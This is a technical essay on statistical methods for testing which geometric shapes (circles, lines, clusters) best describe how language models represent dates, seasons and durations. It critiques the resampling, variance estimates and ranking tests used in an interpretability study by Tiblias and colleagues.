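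A low p-value shows only that the activations carry some information about the labels. A straight line would almost certainly get a low p-value on dates too, since it scored 1.85 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a chance score of about 0.55. Nor does a low p-value show that the dates are in order. As calculated earlier, a model that stored the dates as an unordered list could score about 1.7 on a random split, well above the circle's chance score of 1.01. Testing the order requires the scrambled calendar described earlier, in which prompts with the same date still share a label.

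### Random networks

Shuffling labels removes both the relation between the labels and the text and anything the model has learned. A random-weight control removes only what the model has learned. It keeps the real labels and prompts but takes the activations from a network with the same architecture and random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports that methods for explaining neural networks similarly produce plausible explanations of random networks.

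One experiment trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT, a language model from 2018. With 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, the probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. This comparison measures how much training has added, so a layer that isn't significantly better may still contain the information. For example, a word like "excellent" is strong evidence of a positive review, and a probe can still detect it after it passes through random layers.

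Another experiment randomised the layers of Pythia-160M, a small model, but kept its trained token vectors. On the dataset of places from Gurnee and Tegmark, a linear probe on those vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe after all the random layers still explained 38 percent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end of the model, but much of the geographic information was already in the token vectors.

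The paper suggests several other controls, including partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. A rotation would be useless for SMDS, because ridge regression rotates W to match and the score stays exactly the same. A network with random weights would be informative, but it can't answer the questions, so the researcher should use the prompts that the trained model answered correctly.

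Tiblias and colleagues don't report such a control, though their prompts are a good reason to include one. In both of their printed examples of the date task, the three dates are within about a month of each other (31 August, 27 September and 29 September in one). A network that only mixed the prompt's words together could therefore place the correct date to within a few weeks without working out who came first.

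The problem is worse for seasons. The prompts end with phrases such as "in fall is" or "in spring is", and the label is the season of the correct answer, which the prompt has just named. A network can produce four clean clusters at the final token if it retains only a little information about the previous word. The same applies to warm and cold months and to phases of the day. These three tasks have by far the highest scores in the study, and a random network might score well on all of them.

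## How much does a stress score vary, and what should be reported?

On dates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tiblias and colleagues give the circle a bootstrap score of 2.210 with a standard error of 0.004. The error is small because they averaged 500 resamples of one set of prompts. It measures how precisely they know that average, not how much the score would change with new prompts, a reworded question or another model. Across the seven models in the same table, the circle's score ranges from 1.86 to 2.86. The right error bar depends on whether the claim is about one set of prompts, one model or language models in general.

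### Sources of variation

| What changes | What a reader learns | In the SMDS study |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the split | Whether the score depends on which prompts landed in which fold | 50 folds and 500 bootstrap rounds |
| Sample of prompts | Whether other names, actions and dates would give the same score | One set of up to 500 per model and task |
| Wording of the template | Whether the shape depends on one way of asking | One sentence structure per task |
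| Dataset | Whether the finding extends to other concepts | Eight tasks about time, one about cities |
| Layer | Where in the model the shape is clearest | Every layer, but mainly the best one in the results |
| Model family and size | Whether other models share the shape | Eight models from three families |
| Training seed | Whether training the same model again would give the same shape | No variation |

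The split is the easiest of these to vary and the least informative, because a new split rearranges the same prompts. New wording is a much harder test. Tiblias and colleagues measured the variety of their prompts with BERTScore, which scores how similar two texts are, up to a maximum of 1. Random pairs of date prompts averaged 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the weekday and month prompts of Engels and colleagues. But the extra variety comes from names, actions and dates, because the sentence structure stays the same. Changing the final question turned the circle of dates into clusters, so smaller changes in wording might matter too.

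Differences between models are hard to interpret because several things change at once. The 8B and 70B Llama models ran with 4-bit quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, so they differ from the 3B model in precision as well as size. The prompts also differ, because the analysis keeps only those that a model answered correctly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 81 percent of the date prompts correctly, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered only 36 percent correctly.

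### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. For J independent scores, dividing it by √J gives the standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to lie from the value it estimates.

In the ten-fold results, the circle scored 2.483 on dates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a standard error of 0.020 over 50 folds. If Tiblias and colleagues calculated the standard error in the usual way, the standard deviation was 0.020 × √50, or about 0.14. The score from a single fold of 50 prompts would then typically differ from the average by about 0.14. This calculation assumes that averaging 50 such scores reduces the typical error to about 0.02.

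This would be right if each score came from new data, but all the folds draw on the same 500 prompts. Any two training sets have about 90 percent of their prompts in common, and test sets from different rounds share 5 of their 50 on average. If the 500 prompts are unusually easy to place on a circle, all 50 scores rise together. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the standard deviation doesn't reflect the rise. Repeating the ten folds 1,000 times would lower the calculated standard error to 0.0014 without adding any prompts.

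In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased (correct on average) for every distribution of the data. The variance depends partly on how strongly the held-out errors vary together, which can't be worked out from the errors of one run.

The usual estimate of a cross-validated score's variance divides the variance of the held-out errors by their number. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) identifies what this omits, which is the covariance that arises because the fitted models share training examples. The estimate accounts only for variation among the test examples, so confidence intervals based on it contain the true value less often than they should. Repeating cross-validation doesn't supply the missing covariance. A better estimate needs an extra assumption or extra data.

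### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

The most common correction assumes that every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ. If each score has variance σ², the correction follows in three steps.

1. The variance of the average of J scores is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. The first term doesn't shrink as J grows.
2. Scores that move together look less variable than they are. The variance calculated from them, S², is on average only σ²(1 − ρ).
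3. Combining the two gives S²[1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)] as an estimate of the variance of the average.

The data don't reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, substitute the fraction of the data in the test set. With ten folds, ρ is 0.1 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9, which is also the ratio of test to training examples. The formula becomes

corrected standard error = standard deviation × √(1/J + test size / training size).

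For ten folds repeated five times, the uncorrected factor is √(1/50) = 0.141 and the corrected one is √(1/50 + 1/9) = 0.362. The correction therefore makes error bars about 2.6 times as long, and the circle's standard error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rises from 0.020 to 0.051. More repetitions help little because the corrected factor cannot fall below 1/3.

The correction can considerably weaken the evidence that two scores differ. On dates, the circle scored 3.267 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.797 in its base version, with published standard errors of 0.031 and 0.059. The gap of 0.47 is about seven times its uncorrected standard error, but only 2.8 times the corrected one. It is still unlikely to have arisen by chance from the prompts used.

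The correction is only approximate. A correlation of 0.1 would be exact for repeated random splits if the score were a plain average over test prompts and the projection never changed, because two random test sets of 50 would share 5 prompts, or a tenth, on average. Complete rounds of folds use every prompt equally often, so the right factor in the same idealised case would be 0.33. But real projections change with their training data, and the overlap between training sets makes the scores more strongly correlated. For a projection with thousands of weights, this could easily outweigh the effect of using complete rounds, in which case the corrected error bars would still be too narrow.

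### What 500 bootstrap rounds measure

A standard error of 0.004 over 500 bootstrap rounds corresponds to a standard deviation between rounds of 0.004 × √500, or about 0.09. With 50,000 rounds, the standard error would fall to 0.0004, but the standard deviation would stay at about 0.09. The standard error measures simulation error, which is how close the average over 500 rounds comes to the average over all possible resamples of the same prompts.

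The standard deviation between rounds is a better guide to how much the score would change with a new set of 500 prompts, but it is a rough one because testing the projection on only about 184 prompts per round adds noise. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, a standard deviation of 0.09 between rounds would imply a standard error of about 0.07 for the score. This is close to the 0.051 from the corrected cross-validation and many times larger than 0.004.

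Repetition and bootstrapping increase the number of scores but not the number of observations, although Tiblias and colleagues describe them as ways to "drastically increase experimental observations". That number can be small. On the task about historical events, the base version of Gemma-2-2B answered about 1 percent of 2,000 prompts correctly, or roughly 20. If the analysis used only those, each of the ten folds contained two prompts and therefore a single distance.

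The logarithmic line came first in the ten-fold results for this model, with a score of 1.423 and a standard error of 0.315. In the bootstrap it scored 0.497, and the circle came first with 0.842 and a standard error of 0.013. The bootstrap error is that small because there were 500 rounds, and it can't reflect the uncertainty from using only twenty prompts.

Researchers can avoid guessing a correlation by generating more prompts. They can draw ten separate sets of 500, run the whole analysis on each, including the choice of layer, and calculate the standard deviation of the ten scores. This standard deviation directly estimates the standard error of a score from one set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered about 1,600 of the existing date prompts correctly, enough for three separate sets. The estimate would apply only to prompts from the same template and the same lists of names and actions.

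### Paired differences

A claim that dates form a circle rather than a semicircle depends on the difference between two scores. Their separate error bars don't determine how much that difference varies. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circle's bootstrap score was 2.210 and the semicircle's was 2.035, a gap of 0.175. Their standard errors imply standard deviations between rounds of about 0.09 and 0.11.

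If the two scores varied independently, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(0.09² + 0.11²), or 0.14. The semicircle would then win in about 11 percent of rounds, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve. In practice, a resample with noisy activations will probably lower both scores. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the standard deviation of the gap would be only 0.05, and the semicircle would almost never win. The published averages and errors would be the same in both cases.

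A paper should therefore show the paired difference between the two shapes' scores. In each round, the researcher fits both shapes to the same training prompts, tests them on the same held-out prompts and subtracts one score from the other. The paper can then report the average and standard deviation of these differences, along with the share of rounds in which each shape had the better score. Like the scores, the differences come from overlapping data, so their standard error needs the same correction.

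The published bootstrap scores don't include the differences for each round, but they do allow a comparison between models:

| Model | Circle | Semicircle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.210 | 2.035 | 0.175 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.268 | 2.146 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.862 | 1.712 | 0.150 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.860 | 2.736 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.522 | 2.383 | 0.139 |
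| Gemma-2-2B-it | 2.605 | 2.376 | 0.229 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.810 | 2.741 | 0.069 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Each shape's score varies a lot between models, but the difference between the two shapes' scores varies only about a seventh as much. A model with a high score for one shape also has a high score for the other, presumably because its activations carry more precise information about the date. The circle scores higher in all seven models, although the two shapes would seem indistinguishable if we looked only at their separate scores, with error bars of 0.36 and 0.37.

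Seven out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six of these models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of three networks. Two versions of a network can still give different results, though, since the largest and smallest differences both come from Gemma-2-2B.

Pairing also can't remove an advantage that one shape has in every round, such as the circle's higher chance score, so researchers still need to subtract each shape's shuffled-label score.

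### Training the same model again

The training seed determines the network's random initial weights and the random order of the training text. Two runs with different seeds produce different networks, even with the same architecture and text. If the circle appeared in only some runs, it would be an accident of training rather than a consequence of the architecture and text.

Tiblias and colleagues did not vary the training seed. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models does not replace this test, because the instruction-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Comparing model families gives partial evidence. The circle scores higher than the semicircle in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which differ in seed as well as in data and architecture, so the seed is unlikely to determine which shape has the higher raw score.

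The seed could still explain differences in the size of the scores. For example, the circle scored 2.860 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.268 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without knowing how much the score varies between seeds, nobody can tell whether Qwen's training recipe produces a tighter circle or whether this run produced one by chance.

Researchers could measure how much a stress score varies between training seeds by using MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, two public collections that contain copies of the same model trained with different seeds. These models are much smaller than those in the SMDS study and may fail at questions about three people and three dates, so a test on them would probably need simpler prompts, such as sentences that each mention one weekday or month.

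### An example of a results table

The numbers in this example are invented. The researchers studied how one model represents dates at the last token of the prompt, using 500 prompts that the model answered correctly. They ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, used the same folds for every shape, and chose the layer for each shape within the training folds. To measure the chance level, they shuffled the labels 100 times for every shape. All standard errors include the Nadeau-Bengio correction.

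| Shape | Score | Standard deviation between folds | Standard error | Shuffled-label score | Score above chance | Circle minus this shape, above chance (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 2.31 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.60 | −0.07 (0.02) |
| Circle | 2.48 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.53 | |
| Line | 2.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 1.49 | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Logarithmic line | 1.55 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.48 (0.04) |

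The circle has the highest raw score, but the semicircle is slightly further above chance. With a paired standard error of 0.02, this lead would probably hold on a new set of prompts. The line and the circle score too closely to rank one above the other.

A second table shows how the difference between the circle and the semicircle changed when the researchers varied something other than the split. Its standard deviations need no correction for overlapping folds, because each comes from separate runs of the whole analysis.

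| What changed | Number of runs | Circle minus semicircle, above chance | Standard deviation | Runs with the circle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New set of 500 prompts | 10 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Wording of the template | 4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Model family | 3 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Training seed | 5 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |

These results would support the claim that the semicircle fits slightly better for one wording of the question, including in other models and after retraining, but not the same claim about dates in general, because the circle fit better with two of the four wordings.

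## How should competing shapes be ranked?

The circle scores 0.02 higher than the next best shape on dates in one model and 0.23 higher in another. Both leads count as wins in a ranking, so researchers need a rule for deciding which leads are large enough to matter. Tiblias and colleagues rank the shapes in every fold or bootstrap round and test whether the average ranks differ. These tests are standard, but their results depend heavily on what the researcher counts as one observation.

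### The published rankings

The table covers seven of the eight tasks about time. It leaves out the task on warm and cold months, where nearly every shape fits the two labels equally well. The last column shows how far the leading shape's bootstrap score exceeded the runner-up's, in the models where it came first.

| Task | Leading shape | First place, ten-fold | First place, bootstrap | Lead in score |
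|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 7 of 8 models | 7 of 7 models | 0.02 to 0.23 |
| Times of day | Circle | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Seasons | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Phases of the day | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| How often people do things | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 1.21 to 1.55 |
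| Twentieth-century events | Semicircle | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

In the separate experiment on cities, a sphere ranked first in all three models, ahead of distances along the globe's surface by 0.16 to 0.18, a cylinder by 0.18 to 0.23 and a flat map by 0.30 to 0.37.

These leads vary widely. A lead of 1.21 means stress is 3.4 times lower, while a lead of 0.02 means it is 2 percent lower. Small leads may also reflect the chance levels that favour some shapes. The logarithmic line has the largest leads, but Tiblias and colleagues note that the durations and frequencies in their prompts are spaced logarithmically. They leave open whether the compression comes from the models or from the choice of prompts.

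### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

The Friedman test compares ranks instead of scores. Demšar (2006) recommended it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* for comparing several learning algorithms on many datasets, and it works the same way for shapes. The table below ranks the shapes within each model by their bootstrap scores on dates, with 1 for the best.

| Model | Circle | Semicircle | Log. semicircle | Discrete circle | Line | Log. line | Clusters |
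|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Average rank | 1.00 | 2.29 | 3.43 | 3.71 | 4.57 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

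If all the shapes fitted equally well, each would have an average rank of about 4. The Friedman statistic measures how far the averages spread out from there:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4].

N is the number of rows and k is the number of shapes, both 7 here, and R is a shape's average rank. The squared average ranks sum to 137.7. Subtracting 112 and multiplying by 1.5 gives a test statistic of 38.5. The largest possible value is 42, and anything above 12.6 is significant at the 5 percent level, so the shapes clearly don't all fit equally well.

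To find out which shapes differ, the Nemenyi test calculates a critical difference, the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)).

For seven shapes at the 5 percent level, q is 2.949, so the critical difference is 2.949 × √(56/42), or about 3.4. The circle is 3.57 ranks ahead of the line and further ahead of the logarithmic line and the clusters, so its lead over all three is significant. The circle came first in every model, but its lead over the semicircle, the logarithmic semicircle and the discrete circle is too small to be significant.

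A critical difference diagram marks each shape's average rank on a single axis. A horizontal bar joins any group of shapes whose averages all lie within the critical difference. For the table above, one bar would run from the circle to the discrete circle, and another from the semicircle to the line. The semicircle would lie under both bars, which means that the data can't separate it from the circle or from the line. Demšar calls it "a statistical nonsense" to read such an overlap as membership in two groups. It also helps to check which way the axis runs, because Demšar puts the best ranks on the right.

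The two tests can give different results. Demšar compares four versions of a decision-tree algorithm on 14 datasets. The Friedman test finds a difference among them, but the Nemenyi test can't identify which versions differ, because the best and worst are only 1.18 ranks apart and the critical difference is 1.25.

### How 500 rounds broke the ties

Tiblias and colleagues applied these tests to resamples. After five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, the top-ranked shape was indistinguishable from the shapes ranked second to fourth on most tasks. They then ran 500 bootstrap rounds, repeated the tests and reported a clear winner on every task except warm and cold months.

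The critical difference shrinks as the number of rows grows:

| What counts as a row | Rows | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 3.4 |
| Folds | 50 | 1.27 |
| Bootstrap rounds | 500 | 0.40 |

With 50 folds, the test can't separate a shape that always comes first from one that always comes second, because their average ranks differ by exactly 1, however large the lead. For how often people do things, the logarithmic line's bootstrap stress in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is just over a fifth of the runner-up's, but the test still couldn't separate them with 50 folds if they finished in the same order every time.

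The critical difference falls below 1 at 82 rows, so nine rounds of ten-fold cross-validation (90 rows) instead of five would have separated these shapes without any new prompts. With 500 bootstrap rounds, if two shapes always take the same two neighbouring places, the better one needs to win about 70 percent of rounds. With 50,000 rounds, it would need only 52 percent. The published diagrams average over all seven models. If they count every round in every model as a row, the critical difference is 0.15 and the threshold is below 70 percent.

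Tiblias and colleagues call a shape preferential if it has the best average score and differs significantly from every alternative. Unless two shapes are exactly tied, enough resampling will always produce a preferential shape. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect with two classifiers on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100. The difference became significant though it was less than one percentage point of accuracy.

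### What should count as one observation?

Demšar defines the sample size as the number of independent datasets, not the number of resamples. Some versions of the Friedman test allow several results per dataset, but only if those results are independent. Demšar rules these versions out for resamples because the training sets overlap. By this standard, each model's 500 rounds should be combined into one row.

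Tiblias and colleagues conclude from these tests that the choice of shape is "robust to variation in the underlying data split". The bootstrap is the right way to check that claim, because the claim is about resamples of the same prompts, but it doesn't require a significance test. The share of rounds that each shape won would answer the question directly, and it wouldn't approach certainty just because more rounds were run. The paper also claims that models of different families and sizes share the same shapes, and testing that claim requires each row to be a model.

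Demšar's rule needs some adapting when the question is about one concept. He wanted to know which algorithm works better in general, so a dataset about wine and another about mushrooms could both serve as rows. Someone studying the shape of dates can't add seasons and durations as rows, because a circle fitting seasons poorly is not evidence against a circle for dates. The rows must instead come from separately trained models or independently written sets of prompts, all testing the same concept.

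If the claim is about one model, each row should be a set of prompts with its own template and vocabulary. If it is about language models in general, each row should be a model, with its scores averaged over several such sets. The seven bootstrapped models give only four rows if the base and instruction-tuned versions of a network count as one. If two shapes were equally good, one of them would still win in all four rows about one time in eight, so that result would be weak evidence that one shape is better.

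### The effect of the other candidates

Another weakness of the Nemenyi test is that whether A differs significantly from B can depend on which other candidates are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) discourages its use for this reason.

In the rankings on dates, for example, the circle is 3.57 ranks ahead of the line when all seven shapes are included, which exceeds the critical difference of 3.4. The logarithmic semicircle ranks between the two in every model, so removing it reduces the gap to 2.57. The critical difference for six shapes is 2.85, so the circle no longer beats the line significantly, even though nothing about either shape has changed. A researcher could easily have left the logarithmic semicircle out.

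*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) repeats this objection and adds that the test treats small and large differences the same way.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two candidates being compared, such as the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the differences by size. The circle beats the semicircle in all seven models, which gives a sign-test p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. This is significant on its own, but seven shapes form 21 pairs, and multiplying by 21 to correct for the number of comparisons gives 0.33. A researcher who had named the circle as the favourite in advance would need only six comparisons, for a corrected p-value of 0.09. If all the models agreed, eight independent models would be enough for a significant result after correcting for six comparisons, and ten would be enough for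 all 21.

### A winner that changed

Tiblias and colleagues write that cross-validation and the bootstrap identified the same best shape for each task. This holds for the overall rankings, but not for every model. On the dates task in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the discrete circle came first under cross-validation, with a score of 2.116. Under the bootstrap, the circle came first with 1.862, and the discrete circle scored 1.841.

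The winner also changed in three more of the 49 combinations of model and task in the bootstrap, again excluding warm and cold months. Two were base models that had answered very few of the prompts about twentieth-century events correctly. The third was Gemma-2-2B-it on times of day, where the semicircle had originally won. In all four cases, the circle won in the bootstrap.

The bootstrap fits each projection to fewer different prompts, which can affect the two shapes differently, so its result for Llama should not be treated as correcting an earlier error. The discrete circle won under cross-validation with a score of 2.116, so the circle scored no more than that. The circle's score fell by at most 0.254 under the bootstrap, while the discrete circle's fell by 0.275. With more prompts, the discrete circle might be ahead again.

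The circle and the discrete circle barely differ in stress, at 0.155 and 0.159. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9 across rounds, the circle scores better in about two thirds of them. That would put it about 0.33 ranks ahead on average, which isn't significant even with 500 rounds. The two hypotheses are also similar. Both arrange the dates in a closed loop, and they differ only in whether distance is measured straight across the loop or along it.

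### Margins and probabilities

A researcher can decide in advance how large a difference has to be to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) calls the range of smaller differences a region of practical equivalence, and sets it at one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. The researcher has to choose the limits from experience, and no choice is uniquely correct.

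For stress, a margin of 0.1 in score would be a reasonable start, since it corresponds to a difference of about 10 percent in stress. The logarithmic line's lead exceeds this margin in all seven bootstrapped models on both of its tasks, as does the clusters' lead on seasons. The circle's lead on dates exceeds it in four of the seven models, and the semicircle's lead on twentieth-century events exceeds it in none.

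The average lead is uncertain, and a p-value expresses this uncertainty awkwardly. As Benavoli and colleagues explain, it is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two candidates were equal, not the probability that one is better. A high p-value also doesn't show that they are equal. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible differences before seeing the data, and then uses the data to calculate how probable each difference is.

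Suppose that five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation put the circle ahead of the discrete circle by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between folds. An ordinary t-test treats the 50 differences as independent and gives a p-value of 0.007. The standard error corrected for their dependence is 0.018. Using that error and a prior that favours no particular value, the probability that the circle fits better by any amount is about 86 percent, and the probability that the difference is smaller than 0.1 is above 99.9 percent. Someone relying on the t-test would rank the circle first, but it is more useful to conclude that the two shapes fit about equally well.

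### Description length

Stress compares each shape with its own table of distances, so a circle and a line aren't scored against the same data. Description length, which Voita and Titov used for probes, can score both on the same data if each shape is used to predict the activations from the labels.

For a line, the predicted activation moves in one direction as the date advances. For a circle, it moves in two directions, following the sine and cosine of the date. For clusters, it is the average activation for each label. The researcher fits each shape to the training prompts and counts the bits needed to encode the held-out activations, given the predictions. All the shapes are therefore compared on the same data, and the one that needs the fewest bits ranks first. However, most of the bits encode names, actions and everything else in the prompt, so the differences between shapes may be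 small.

Description length can also help compare ways of breaking activations into parts without using labels. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces the block-sparse featurizer, which assumes that each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional regions, with one region per concept. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that this method switches whole groups of directions, called blocks, on and off, rather than single directions as an ordinary sparse autoencoder does. The featurizer can therefore treat a circle of colours as a single unit.

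If a dictionary has 4,096 directions grouped into 2,048 pairs, naming one pair takes 11 bits, while naming two separate directions takes 23. The coordinates take the same number of bits either way, so a concept that always uses both directions in a pair takes 12 fewer bits to encode as a pair. If each value of the concept used only one direction, encoding the pair would save one bit on the name but use more than that on an unnecessary second coordinate. This comparison can therefore favour a two-dimensional shape over separate features. Unless the code also exploits the curve on which the points lie, the comparison can't distinguish a circle from a semicircle, because both need two dimensions.

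### Noise ceilings

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare theories of how the brain represents a set of images. Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023), resample the stimuli and the subjects together, because a good theory should hold for new images as well as new people. The equivalent for language models would be to draw a set of models and a set of dates, both with replacement, recalculate the difference between two shapes, and repeat. A researcher would have to leave out pairs of two copies of the same date, since the distance between them is zero under every shape.

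Researchers also estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any theory could reach given the noise in the data. The usual method predicts each subject's distances from the average across subjects. Including the predicted subject in that average makes the estimate slightly too high, and leaving the subject out makes it slightly too low, so the true ceiling should lie between the two.

The SMDS rankings would be much easier to interpret with a ceiling, meaning the best score that noisy activations allow. Tiblias and colleagues don't report one. The circle's bootstrap score of 2.27 on dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct might be close to the ceiling, in which case there would be little point in looking for a better shape. It might also be far below the ceiling, and the circle only the best of seven poor candidates. One could estimate the ceiling by writing two independent sets of prompts about the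 same dates and measuring how well the distances in one set predict those in the other. Both sets of distances would have to come from the same projection, because SMDS scores only a small part of activation space.

### When to report a tie

Researchers should report a tie if the lead is probably within the margin they chose in advance, if it is no larger than the difference between the shapes' chance levels, or if the winner changes with the resampling method or the wording of the prompts. A tie can still be informative. For base Llama-3.2-3B, "Dates form a closed loop, but it is unclear how distance changes around it" summarizes the results better than naming either circle as the winner.

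Two candidate shapes can have close scores because they predict nearly the same distances. For dates spread evenly over the year, the distances that a line requires have a correlation of 0.99 with those that a semicircle requires, so the two shapes will have similar scores even if the model has only one representation. The correlation between the circle and the semicircle is lower, at 0.74, but still high. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that close scores may mean that a model uses several geometries at once, which is possible, but similar predictions are a simpler explanation.

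More resampling does little to distinguish such shapes. Testing them on the pairs of dates whose predicted distances differ most would be better. For example, 27 December and 5 January should be 0.14 apart on a circle of radius 1 but 2.00 apart on the semicircle. Holding out December and January as one contiguous range would show whether the two months land next to each other or at opposite ends.

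## What does low held-out stress leave undecided?

Low held-out stress shows that a projection fitted to some prompts puts other prompts of the same kind roughly where a candidate shape requires. Researchers often also want to conclude that the model arranges the concept in that shape, that the arrangement doesn't come from the choice of prompts, that the model uses it to answer questions, and that it would appear in other text and other models. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

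### Several shapes can fit the same activations

A comparison covers only the shapes the researcher lists, and several of them may fit. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, clusters had the best bootstrap score on seasons, at 6.85. The semicircle scored 6.55, the circle 6.52 and the line 6.31, so all four shapes had stress below 0.002. These shapes seem to contradict each other, since a line puts some seasons between others and clusters keep all four seasons equally far apart.

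The contradiction disappears if the activations cluster around four centres, one for each season. Unless the centres lie in a single plane, a linear map can send them to any four points, including four points on a line or the corners of a tetrahedron. Held-out prompts fall near their own season's centre, so they fit whichever shape the researcher chose. The high scores show that the model separates the seasons at this site, but they are little evidence of how it arranges them.

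Tiblias and colleagues propose that models often build several valid representations of a concept, and perhaps choose between them depending on the task. They call this representational polymorphism and argue that it isn't an artifact of SMDS, because shuffled labels give high stress. But that control only shows that SMDS doesn't find good fits when the activations carry no information about the labels. It can't distinguish a model with two representations from a model with one representation that fits two candidate shapes. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest developing more discriminative metrics, which is consistent with the rival explanation that stress distinguishes shapes poorly.

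Dates allow a sharper check. Suppose the activations form a perfect circle and contain no other information about the date. To fit a line, the regression has to flatten the circle, which puts some distant dates, such as 1 January and 2 July, in the same place. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, the line's stress is 0.26, which corresponds to a score of 1.34. The table gives similar noise-free calculations for other shapes. All these calculations are new, and no reviewer has checked them.

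| Shape of the activations | Score for a line | Score for a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 1.34 | No limit |
| Three quarters of a circle | 2.49 | 3.31 |
| Semicircle | 4.24 | 2.40 |
| Straight line | No limit | 1.14 |
| Bootstrap scores of the seven models | 1.45 to 2.40 | 1.86 to 2.86 |

All seven models score higher on the line than a perfect circle would allow, so their activations must contain something besides a circle. A straight line alone can't explain the circle scores either. The models may have both a circle and a separate direction that runs from January to December. They may instead have a single arc of a little under three quarters of a circle, which wasn't among the seven candidates but could produce roughly these scores when blurred by noise. Or each month may have its own direction, in which case W can map the months to any arrangement.

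An arc would suit the task better than a full circle because it has a gap between the end of December and the start of January. The prompts are questions about who did something first, and on a circle 27 December and 5 January are close together, with nothing to show which comes earlier in the year.

Researchers could test these possibilities by removing from the activations the directions that the circle's projection uses, then refitting the line. If the line's score falls to chance, both shapes came from the same directions, as they would with an arc. If the score hardly changes, the model has a separate direction for the line. If each month has its own direction, the score should fall partway to chance.

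### The choice of prompts

Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic spacing of their prompts may have helped the logarithmic line fit durations best. They drew durations from a list of 38 entries, 22 of which are a month or shorter. Those 22 entries occupy the first 2 percent of an ordinary line from one day to four years, but the first 47 percent of a logarithmic line.

The logarithmic line could score better than an ordinary line even if the model had no logarithmic scale. Only six of the 38 entries are longer than a year, but they account for most of the distance on an ordinary line, so its score depends heavily on how well W places a small share of the prompts. The logarithmic line spaces the expressions more evenly, so each of them contributes to the fit. A model that represented only the order of the expressions, from "1 day" to "4 years", would also look more logarithmic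 than linear.

New prompts with durations at equal intervals, such as every 40 days up to four years, could settle this, because a representation that encoded only their order would look linear. If the logarithmic line still fit better, the compression would be much more likely to come from the model.

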